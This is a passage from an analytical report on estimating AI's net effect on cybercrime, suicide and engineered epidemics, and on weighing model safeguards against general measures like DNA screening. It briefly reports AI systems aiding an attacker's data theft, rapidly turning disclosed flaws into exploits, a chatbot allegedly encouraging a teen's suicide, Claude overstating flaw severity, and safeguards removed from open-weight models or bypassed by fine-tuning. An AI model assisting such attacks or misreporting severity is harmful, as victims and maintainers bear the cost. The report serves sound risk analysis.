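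AI companies can see more than victims can because they have records of what a criminal asked for. Lukosiute and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of an attacker who used Claude to search a victim's databases, extract information and sort it by its intelligence value. The report is good evidence of what AI did in that attack, but it doesn't settle whether the attacker would have managed with ordinary software and a few more people.

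### Why yearly totals cannot settle it

Even a large addition from AI may not show up in total losses, as Lukosiute and colleagues explain. An extra $100 billion a year would be a 20 per cent rise on their estimate of $500 billion, $10 billion would be 2 per cent, and $1 billion would be 0.2 per cent. All three increases are far smaller than the $900 billion width of their uncertainty interval, so damage of $500 billion and damage of $600 billion both fit the data comfortably.

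Amounts of this size matter to companies and legislators. OpenAI's safety framework puts catastrophic harm at hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, puts it at $1 billion, but for a single incident, not a year of small frauds. AI could add hundreds of billions of dollars in harm without anyone being able to show it from the totals.

The wide interval does not quite prove the point, though, because a survey that asked the same questions every year could detect a rise in cybercrime even if its estimate of the level was badly wrong. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy will still show whether someone has gained weight. Lukosiute and colleagues call for more frequent surveys with the same questions in several countries, which would help.

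However, the errors in the existing data change from year to year. If the share of victims who complain to the FBI rose from 10 to 12 per cent, and the new complainants had lost as much on average as the old ones, reported losses would rise by a fifth with no increase in crime.

Even a perfect record of total losses over time would not show what caused them. Reported losses were already growing steeply before ChatGPT, so a 20 per cent addition from AI could be mistaken for ordinary growth. And if AI defences prevented as much harm as AI attacks added, the total would not change.

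### Looking for AI's traces instead

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for signs that criminals have adopted AI and that it is helping them:

- code in captured malware that shows signs of AI authorship
- discussion of AI tools on criminal forums
- changes in how many people fraud operations employ, and for what work
- records from security software that show attacks becoming more sophisticated
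- regular tests of what AI can do at each stage of typical crimes

Most of these are better evidence of AI use than of harm. Enthusiastic forum posts about a new chatbot may be advertising, and malware written by AI may do no more damage than the malware it replaced.

Employment in scam centres reflects the economics of the crime more directly, but it is hard to interpret. The centres will need fewer forced workers if AI can run scams more cheaply, but they may want more if AI makes each worker more profitable, so either a fall or a rise in employment could be a sign that AI is adding to fraud. The amount stolen per worker might be more informative. The United Nations multiplied the number of workers in ten Southeast Asian countries by the average amount each one steals to estimate that scam networks take between $27.4 billion and $36.5 billion a year. If that average rose sharply while the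 methods stayed the same, AI would be a plausible explanation.

One proposal for combining such evidence starts with a set of typical attacks that covers the main kinds of cybercrime, weighted by the damage each kind does. Researchers would track signs of AI use for every attack in the set. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would periodically review the evidence and judge whether AI had raised the damage from any kind of crime by an agreed amount, such as 20 per cent.

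The weights would have to come from the same poor data on losses, but an error in them would matter less than when looking for small changes in the total. The panel's judgement is a harder problem. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, nine experts estimated privately, discussed their reasons and estimated again, and they still differed widely on quantities such as the number of attackers. A standing panel would probably also end up with a wide range, but it would at least be a range for what AI adds, which a foundation could use directly to compare the two grants.

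## When AI prevents some of the same harm

Anterola and colleagues estimated that AI would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, but they set the effect of AI defences to zero. If AI also prevented $70 billion of damage a year, the net amount it added would be about −$2 billion.

AI can prevent some of the same harm it adds to because criminals and defenders need much the same skills. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser can find it for a thief or for the browser's maker, and a model that can write a convincing fake message from a bank is probably also good at recognising one.

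Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The $1.5 million counts towards D only if the bank's staff would not have stopped the transfer without the model's help. Nobody seems to have added up such cases into a yearly total.

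### From found flaws to installed fixes

The best-documented defensive use of AI is finding flaws in software. In early 2026 an Anthropic model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 more flaws.

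Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By late May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows how hard it is to get them fixed. Anyone may inspect and reuse such software, and volunteers often maintain it. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, well over half of them without an independent check. It knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed, about 12 per cent of those reported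 and less than 2 per cent of all the possible flaws.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has compared the dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger, about a third of the dashboard's number. Garrity had also been unable to reconcile the two records in an earlier comparison, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

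The low share of fixes is partly due to timing. More than half of the ledger's entries date from after early September, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the ledger gained only 15 fixes over the same two months, so either it is badly out of date or maintainers are falling behind.

There are good reasons to think that open-source maintainers are falling behind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Only about one report in ten over the past year led to a published vulnerability, and a false report takes about as much expert time as a real one. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports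 he had received through Glasswing and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

AI can also write fixes, though these need checking. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study of AI-written patches, which found that half of them didn't work. Companies that repair their own code seem to move faster than volunteers. Anthropic says its business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

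A fix protects nobody until people install it. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches looked at flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully dealt with 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. These data end in October 2025, before AI began finding flaws in large numbers, so AI did not cause the delay, but the extra flaws will probably lengthen it. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites a study that put the time taken to remove half of the flaws in third-party components at 358 days.

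Even an installed fix reduces damage only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. Garrity says attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws Glasswing has published. This may be because the fixes came in time or because nobody would have bothered with those flaws. The number of fixes therefore cannot be converted into a dollar estimate of the harm AI has prevented, and no one seems to have tried.

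### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Schneier told Transformer in 2025, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that nobody really knew how AI's effects on attack and defence would work out. He expected defenders to gain more in the long run but called the interim "kind of scary". He also said AI was still bad at breaking into a network on its own. By 2026 he had changed his mind on that last point, writing in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that AI models can hack into networks and steal data with little detailed direction.

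In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier is optimistic about the long run because repairs last. He argues that finding a flaw is worth more to defenders than to attackers, because a defender can remove the flaw so that no attacker can use it.

This advantage is small as long as both sides find only a few of the existing flaws. In the past, according to Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, attackers and defenders each searched only a small part of a huge amount of code. He expects AI to make the search much more thorough and eventually favour defence, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

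A simple calculation suggests that the transition could be difficult even if patches were instant. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently and equally well. If each side finds 5 per cent, attackers find 50 flaws, of which defenders have fixed two or three, so about 47 remain usable. If each side finds half, attackers find 500 and can still use 250. If each side finds 99 per cent, attackers can use about 10. Improving both sides' tools equally therefore helps attackers a great deal before it helps defenders. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since researchers who use AI already send maintainers duplicate reports. Where both sides' tools find the same flaws, defenders who search first and patch quickly do well.

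Others doubt that there is one answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that some will favour attackers and others defenders. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered a group of experts, who thought that AI had not yet changed the basic balance (*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, 2026). They blamed defenders' slow adoption of AI less on the technology than on regulation, the cost of integrating new tools and the number of alerts analysts already face. A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) judged that the situation favoured attackers and might do so for some time. He dismissed the Firefox result as a guide to what other defenders can expect, because Mozilla had access to Mythos before attackers did.

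These are all judgements about who has the advantage, and none is an estimate of A − D. For cybercrime, it is unknown whether the net increment is positive or negative. Rescorla's view seems more plausible for 2026, given how few of the fixes have reached users, but the evidence is also consistent with a small negative increment.

### Self-harm

Even less is known about suicide and self-harm, although the total is better measured than for cybercrime. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, so that figure is close to a baseline, at least for chatbots. Non-fatal self-harm is far more common, and health services record much of it badly or not at all.

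The evidence that chatbots help comes mostly from programs that clinicians built for the purpose. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of one, Therabot, in 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got the chatbot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further in the group with the chatbot. But the researchers monitored the conversations, which nobody does for most people who confide in a general chatbot. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on deaths.

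The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases involving general chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Cases like this one can show how a chatbot might do harm, but not how often it does. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend, because they have no reason to sue.

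OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. The figure measures neither A nor D, since most of these people would presumably have been in distress without a chatbot. But with so many people, even a slight average effect in either direction could matter a great deal. There seems to be no estimate of the net effect, and the trials and lawsuits concern such different products that subtracting one from the other would make no sense.

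A developer still has to decide how its chatbot should respond when a user mentions suicide. Ending every such conversation would prevent some harmful replies, but it would also turn away people whom the conversation might have helped.

### Why a negative net does not settle whether to block misuse

The same trade-off is easier to calculate for cybercrime, using invented figures. Suppose AI enables $60 billion of damage a year and prevents $80 billion, so the net increment is −$20 billion. A safeguard that blocks half the misuse and has no other effect would still save $30 billion a year. Safeguards against misuse can therefore be useful even when AI reduces cybercrime overall.

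Most safeguards also get in the way of some defenders. If this one forfeits 20 per cent of the defensive benefit, it costs $16 billion and still comes out $14 billion ahead. If it forfeits 40 per cent, it costs $32 billion and makes things worse by $2 billion. With a baseline of $500 billion, also invented, total harm before the safeguard is $480 billion, and the results are as follows:

| Defensive benefit forfeited | Misuse blocked | Benefit lost | Net saving | Total harm afterwards |
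|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30bn | $0bn | $30bn | $450bn |
| 20% | $30bn | $16bn | $14bn | $466bn |
| 37.5% | $30bn | $30bn | $0bn | $480bn |
| 40% | $30bn | $32bn | −$2bn | $482bn |

In general, if a safeguard blocks a share b of AI-enabled harm and forfeits a share f of AI-prevented harm, it reduces total harm when

b × A > f × D.

Here the break-even value of f is (0.5 × 60) ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent. The baseline does not appear in the condition.

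The sign of A − D shows whether this class of harm would be smaller if nobody used AI. That matters to someone deciding whether to welcome the technology as a whole, but it can mislead someone choosing a safeguard, either into adopting a bad one or into rejecting a good one. Suppose AI enables $60 billion of cybercrime losses (A) and prevents $40 billion (D), so that it makes cybercrime worse on balance. A safeguard that blocks 10 per cent of the misuse but forfeits 20 per cent of the benefit saves $6 billion and loses $8 billion, so it does more harm than good.

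The sign of the net, A minus D, decides whether a measure helps in one special case. If the measure does not distinguish between attackers and defenders and takes the same share from both, b equals f, and it helps only if A is larger than D. Withdrawing a model from everyone roughly fits this case. The sign matters less as a safeguard becomes more selective.

The main dispute is therefore whether safeguards can be selective. Schneier thinks that restricting what the model knows cannot work, because repairing a flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it. He compares this to medicine, where doctors can't be taught to treat poisoning without also learning how to poison. If he is right, removing the knowledge pushes f up towards b. Restricting access by user is more promising. Anthropic runs a programme that lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against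 cyber misuse. Checking who the user is should lower f without lowering b much, provided that the checks are good and legitimate defenders apply.

### When the gains arrive, and who gets them

A fix can help attackers before it helps most users. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patch gives attackers a guide to the flaw it repairs. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet updated. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, Anthropic found that its model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours, rather than the days or weeks this used to take. The median time to install a fix, which Verizon puts at 43 days, leaves a long time for such attacks.

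Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is released is also becoming less useful. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer who found that his own AI agents could work out an attack well before the public patch, from a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

A yearly net figure can hide preventable harm. Suppose AI adds $40 billion of damage between January and June, and the resulting fixes prevent $50 billion between July and December. The net for the year is −$10 billion, but a safeguard that kept attackers away from the model until July, while defenders went on using it, would have saved another $40 billion. This is roughly the reasoning behind giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. The head start may be short, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon.

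The yearly figure also combines organisations with very different prospects. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77 per cent of the organisations surveyed said they used AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing. But 54 per cent named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle, which is presumably a bigger problem for a village clinic than for a bank. Rescorla points out that many hospitals, water systems and other critical services have too little money for security, and so do many of the open-source projects that everyone else depends on. If large companies become harder to attack, criminals may also move on to smaller ones, which would then suffer some of the damage that AI seems to prevent.

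Suppose that, in the example with $60 billion of AI-enabled damage and $80 billion of defensive benefit, large organisations receive all of the benefit while the damage falls equally on large and small ones. AI then leaves the large organisations $50 billion better off and the small ones $30 billion worse off. The safeguard that blocks half the misuse and forfeits 40 per cent of the benefit costs the large organisations $17 billion and saves the small ones $15 billion. This is a net loss of $2 billion, but a foundation that cares more about rural hospitals than about banks could reasonably support the safeguard.

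## Which measures reach the whole harm and which reach only AI's part

A foundation that cares most about rural hospitals could also pay someone to keep the hospitals' software up to date. This would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, while a safeguard on an AI model would stop only some of the attackers who use AI.

The two measures act at different points between a criminal's intention and the damage, a sequence that Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the misuse chain in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Someone who wants to do harm first needs the means, some of which come from AI and some from elsewhere. They then carry out the misuse, it does damage, and other people respond. Somebody who uses AI to design a poison, for instance, still has to obtain the ingredients, make the poison and get it to a victim. A control on the ingredients also stops a poisoner who found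 the recipe in a library.

### Measures that act on the AI model

An AI developer can act early in the chain by training its model to refuse certain requests, or by adding filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It can monitor usage for suspicious patterns across many conversations, since each request in a fraud may look harmless by itself. It can also check who its customers are and exclude known scammers or suspected terrorists. These are all targeted measures, and they also block some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

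Refusals, monitoring and access limits work best when the model stays on the developer's own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can run the model. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot see what people ask it or ban anyone from using it. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a small team with the weights can also cheaply remove safeguards trained into the model itself.

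Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is probably sturdier, but even that can fail. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that users of Evo, an AI model for biological design, got around this safeguard by further training the model on the viral data its makers had left out.

Suppose 4 of the 10 AI-enabled frauds in the earlier example depend on open-weight models. Even perfect safeguards at every company that keeps its weights private can then reach only the other 6. If half of the fraudsters those safeguards block switch to an open-weight model and succeed, the safeguards prevent 3 frauds.

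Bernardi and colleagues expect this kind of measure to become less effective as AI spreads. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. The very best models may well stay with a few organisations, but a criminal only needs one that is good enough for the crime. A scammer who wants fluent letters in a foreign language probably had a good enough model years ago. Safeguards on the newest models are therefore most useful against crimes that older models cannot help with, and they may only delay even those.

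### Measures that act on everything else

Bernardi and colleagues want more work on what they call societal adaptation, which means reducing the damage from an AI capability, assuming people have it. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and give the example of a criminal who uses AI to send tailored fake messages to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train people to recognise such messages and let only a few of them open sensitive files (defence). It can keep some false documents on its servers, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful (remedy).

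These steps work just as well against a criminal who writes his own messages, so they are general measures. But some adaptation is targeted, such as a label on AI-generated videos. The label counts as adaptation because it leaves the AI capability unchanged, but it does nothing about a video in which a human actor plays the bank manager.

It also doesn't matter whether the measure itself uses AI. A bank that uses AI to spot suspicious payments is taking a general measure if the system also catches fraud committed without AI.

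| Measure | Where it acts | Harm it can reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | The request for help | AI-enabled only | Open weights, disguised requests |
| Usage monitoring | The pattern of use | AI-enabled only | Open weights, use spread over several models |
| Access limits | Who gets the model | AI-enabled only | Leaked or stolen weights, rival models |
| Labels on AI content | The victim's judgement | AI-enabled only | Content that carries no label |
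| Payment delays | The transfer of money | Fraud paid through a bank | Other ways to pay |
| Software patching | The flaw an attacker needs | Attacks through flaws that someone has found | Updates that nobody installs |
| Screening of DNA orders | The materials | Attacks that need made-to-order DNA | Companies that don't screen, unfamiliar sequences |
| Disease surveillance | The first infections | Any epidemic, including natural ones | How fast governments respond |

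None of the general measures reaches everything in its class of harm, and what they miss depends mostly on the criminal's method.

DNA screening applies to orders whether or not an AI helped to plan them. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies, and somebody who wanted to build a virus might do the same. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his own DNA company and others check each order for sequences associated with pathogens or toxins. If they find one, they investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening can't stop someone who steals a virus from a laboratory, and it would probably do little about accidents in laboratories that have good reasons to order such DNA.

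Disease surveillance acts much later, too late to prevent the first infections. Health authorities collect reports from hospitals and laboratories, or test sewage for traces of a virus, to notice an outbreak while it is still small. This gives governments more time to isolate patients and prepare vaccines, whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal.

### What experts expect for engineered epidemics

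Terrorists have never caused a large epidemic, so nobody can measure this harm the way they can measure fraud with surveys. Total harm here has to mean expected harm, which is the chance of such an epidemic in a given year multiplied by the deaths it would cause. People have to estimate that chance using their judgement.

The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

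The median expert's answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent assuming that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other 12 AI capabilities the experts considered raised their estimates by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

If the 0.3 per cent is the risk without AI's help, then AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or four-fifths of the risk. In the FBI's figures for cybercrime, losses that people link to AI make up about 4 per cent. The difference makes sense, because plenty of people already know how to run a scam but very few know how to make a virus. Giving the same skill to many more people could multiply the number who are able to cause an epidemic. (The 0.3 per cent is really a forecast for 2028 with whatever AI the experts expected by then, so the risk in a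 world without AI may be a little lower and AI's share a little higher.)

The experts also considered a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast there was 1.25 per cent. This is oddly lower than 1.5 per cent, since helping half of non-experts make a real virus seems much harder than passing a test. The difference is probably noise, which is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

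In the influenza scenario, the median forecast dropped to 0.4 per cent if two safeguards were in place. The targeted safeguard would keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Under the general safeguard, major economies would require DNA companies to screen both orders and customers. Together they removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

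A forecast for both safeguards together doesn't show how much each contributes. If they worked independently and equally well, either one alone would cut the risk by about 43 per cent, from 1.25 to 0.7 per cent. But the joint result would still be 0.4 per cent if screening alone cut the risk by 60 per cent and the AI safeguards alone cut it by 20 per cent, or the other way round. Someone who can pay for only one safeguard would need to know which of these cases is closest to the truth.

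### How far the 1.5 per cent applies now

The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. Taken literally, this finding would put the risk at around 1.5 per cent already.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that forecasters don't take it literally. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The two surveys asked different people a different question, so they don't strictly contradict each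 other. Still, AI's success on the test seems to have changed opinion much less than the first survey implied.

The later survey was about the laboratory trial described earlier, in which novices with AI did no better than those without it at completing the core tasks. The forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with a median of 40 per cent, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16 per cent. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately put it at 0.1 per cent. This is some reason to think the experts in the first survey were too worried, though predicting one trial accurately doesn't mean those 15 people are right about the risk of terrorism.

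Parry and colleagues also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 5 per cent of the group without AI did, the median forecast would be 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent of the AI group succeeded. In the first case, AI would account for more than half of the risk. So the four-fifths share describes a possible future, and AI's share today could be far smaller.

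### Where the added risk would come from

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk into steps, so one can see which assumptions produce the increase. His model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, a lower bar than in the surveys. The model multiplies six quantities:

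- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who would also get past practical obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the deaths if it does

In the main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. There are no safeguards against either. Righetti's central values for the quantities that differ between groups or change with AI are:

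| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, AI scenario | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

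Righetti assumes that about two-thirds of the capable PhDs, and between a quarter and a third of the others, would get past the practical obstacles. (His tables label these figures as the shares who would be caught, but his totals fit much better if they are success rates.) In his model, one attack in five would become an epidemic, with about 2.5 million deaths.

On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1.0 per cent, and AI accounts for roughly 85 per cent of that risk. In the baseline, about 70 per cent of the risk comes from the small group of biology PhDs. In the AI scenario, about 60 per cent comes from science graduates, because there are so many of them.

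In the last two rows of the table, Righetti assumes that people outside the PhD group would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI made success more likely. This is a guess about the motives of very rare people, and without it the risk in the AI scenario would be about 40 per cent lower.

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he equates the additional 12,000 to about $100 billion. His range for the 14,000 is 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median of many simulations, and a few with enormous death tolls would put the average, which is the expected value, well above it.

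Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their estimates were not independent of his. His model and the first survey aren't independent either, since he co-wrote that study and drew on its answers.

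AI's large share also depends on leaving out natural epidemics. Righetti notes that COVID-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths. One pandemic of that size per century would average 200,000 deaths a year, and the 12,000 that AI adds in his scenario would be less than 6 per cent of the combined total. Counting only human-caused epidemics is right for assessing DNA screening, which does nothing about natural ones, but would be a mistake for disease surveillance, which can detect both.

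### How AI can make a general measure more valuable

Righetti's model also shows why a large AI share is no reason to reject general measures. If DNA screening stopped half of all attacks, it would cut the yearly risk in his baseline from 0.15 to 0.075 per cent and save about 1,000 expected lives a year. In the AI scenario, it would cut the risk from 1.05 to 0.525 per cent and save about 7,000, because there is more risk to remove.

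At present, most people who wanted to make a virus would fail for lack of skill, so controlling the materials stops only the few who would otherwise succeed. If AI supplied the skill, the materials would become the main obstacle for many more people. Anderljung and Hazell describe a similar approach to chemical weapons, where export controls focus more on the chemicals and their ingredients than on the knowledge of how to make the weapons.

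AI may also make screening less reliable. Gammack warns that comparing orders with known pathogens works less well once AI can make a dangerous sequence look different, and CSIS expects list-based screening to miss some AI-generated sequences. But screening could become much less effective and still prevent more deaths than before. If AI cut the share of attacks that screening stops from 50 to 10 per cent, screening would still remove about 0.1 percentage points of risk in the AI scenario, compared with 0.075 in the baseline.

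The value of screening also depends on how well the AI safeguards work. If developers prevented all the harm that AI adds in Righetti's scenario, screening would go back to saving 1,000 lives a year. The experts he interviewed compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters less if the next slice covers it. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favoured layers of defence, including both screening and safeguards on AI models. Neither group's advice settles which layer should get additional funding first.

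### How widely DNA screening is in force

The usual objection to general measures is that they are slow and need many institutions to cooperate, and so far this has been true of DNA screening. Gammack calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system". Many providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays some orders, and a company that skips it may win the customers that others turn away. Gammack's company would benefit if the law imposed the same costs on its competitors, but his account of the incentives is convincing.

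The United States has moved part of the way towards a legal requirement. The new federal policy covers only government-funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover everyone else, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A Senate bill from January 2026 would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make providers screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). California has a similar bill, but Gammack points out that customers could easily evade a patchwork of state rules.

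One large country's rules might still have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. This would require much less diplomacy than a treaty. Hopkins also lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles.

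Even if supporters of screening met their goals, some dangerous orders could still get through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says the funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent refers to providers that screen, an attacker who picked a company at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of choosing one that recognised the order. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen would be much more likely to avoid detection, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information from outsiders.

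The timing is a more serious problem than the gaps. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that screening is not on track to be effective enough before high-risk AI models are widely available. The experts' forecasts are not very reassuring, since AI passed the virology test years before most of them expected.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when the possible harm is large, other measures are insufficient and there is a precise way to intervene. Engineered epidemics meet the first two conditions better than most fraud does, at least until screening covers more of the market. Restrictions on AI models could protect people in the meantime, but the forecast of 0.4 per cent assumed both that the law required screening and that the most advanced models stayed proprietary. If a model that could teach novices to make viruses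 had open weights, its developer could not withdraw it, and much more would depend on DNA companies and health authorities.

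## Comparing the measures: a rule and worked figures

A foundation may have to choose between DNA screening and safeguards on AI models, or between payment delays and safeguards on a chatbot. Which option would prevent more damage for the same money depends on the AI share and on how effective each measure is.

Let g be the fraction of total harm that the general measure cuts, and t the fraction of AI-enabled harm that the targeted measure cuts. In a year the general measure prevents g × H and the targeted measure prevents t × A. If they cost the same, the general measure is better when

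g × H > t × A.

Dividing both sides by t × H gives

A/H < g/t.

So the general measure prevents more harm when the AI share is below g/t. AI enabled 10 of the small country's 106 frauds, an AI share of 9.4 per cent. If payment delays stop 5 per cent of all fraud and chatbot safeguards stop half of the AI-enabled fraud, g/t is 10 per cent. The delays therefore prevent slightly more frauds, 5.3 against 5.

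If g is at least as large as t, the general measure prevents more harm whatever the AI share, because it cuts AI's part at least as much and also cuts some of the baseline. The comparison is difficult only when the targeted measure is much better at cutting AI's part.

### Figures for cybercrime

Suppose the baseline is $500 billion a year, AI prevents nothing (D = 0), g is 2 per cent and t is 30 per cent. Both percentages are invented. A general measure would have a g of 2 per cent if it reached 40 per cent of the damage and stopped 5 per cent of what it reached. The chatbot safeguards in the earlier example prevented 3 of 10 AI-enabled frauds once open-weight models were taken into account, giving a t of 30 per cent.

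The threshold g/t is then 6.7 per cent. Since H is $500 billion plus A, the two measures save the same amount when

A = (0.02 × $500 billion) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02) ≈ $36 billion.

| AI-enabled harm | Total harm | AI share | General measure saves | Targeted measure saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
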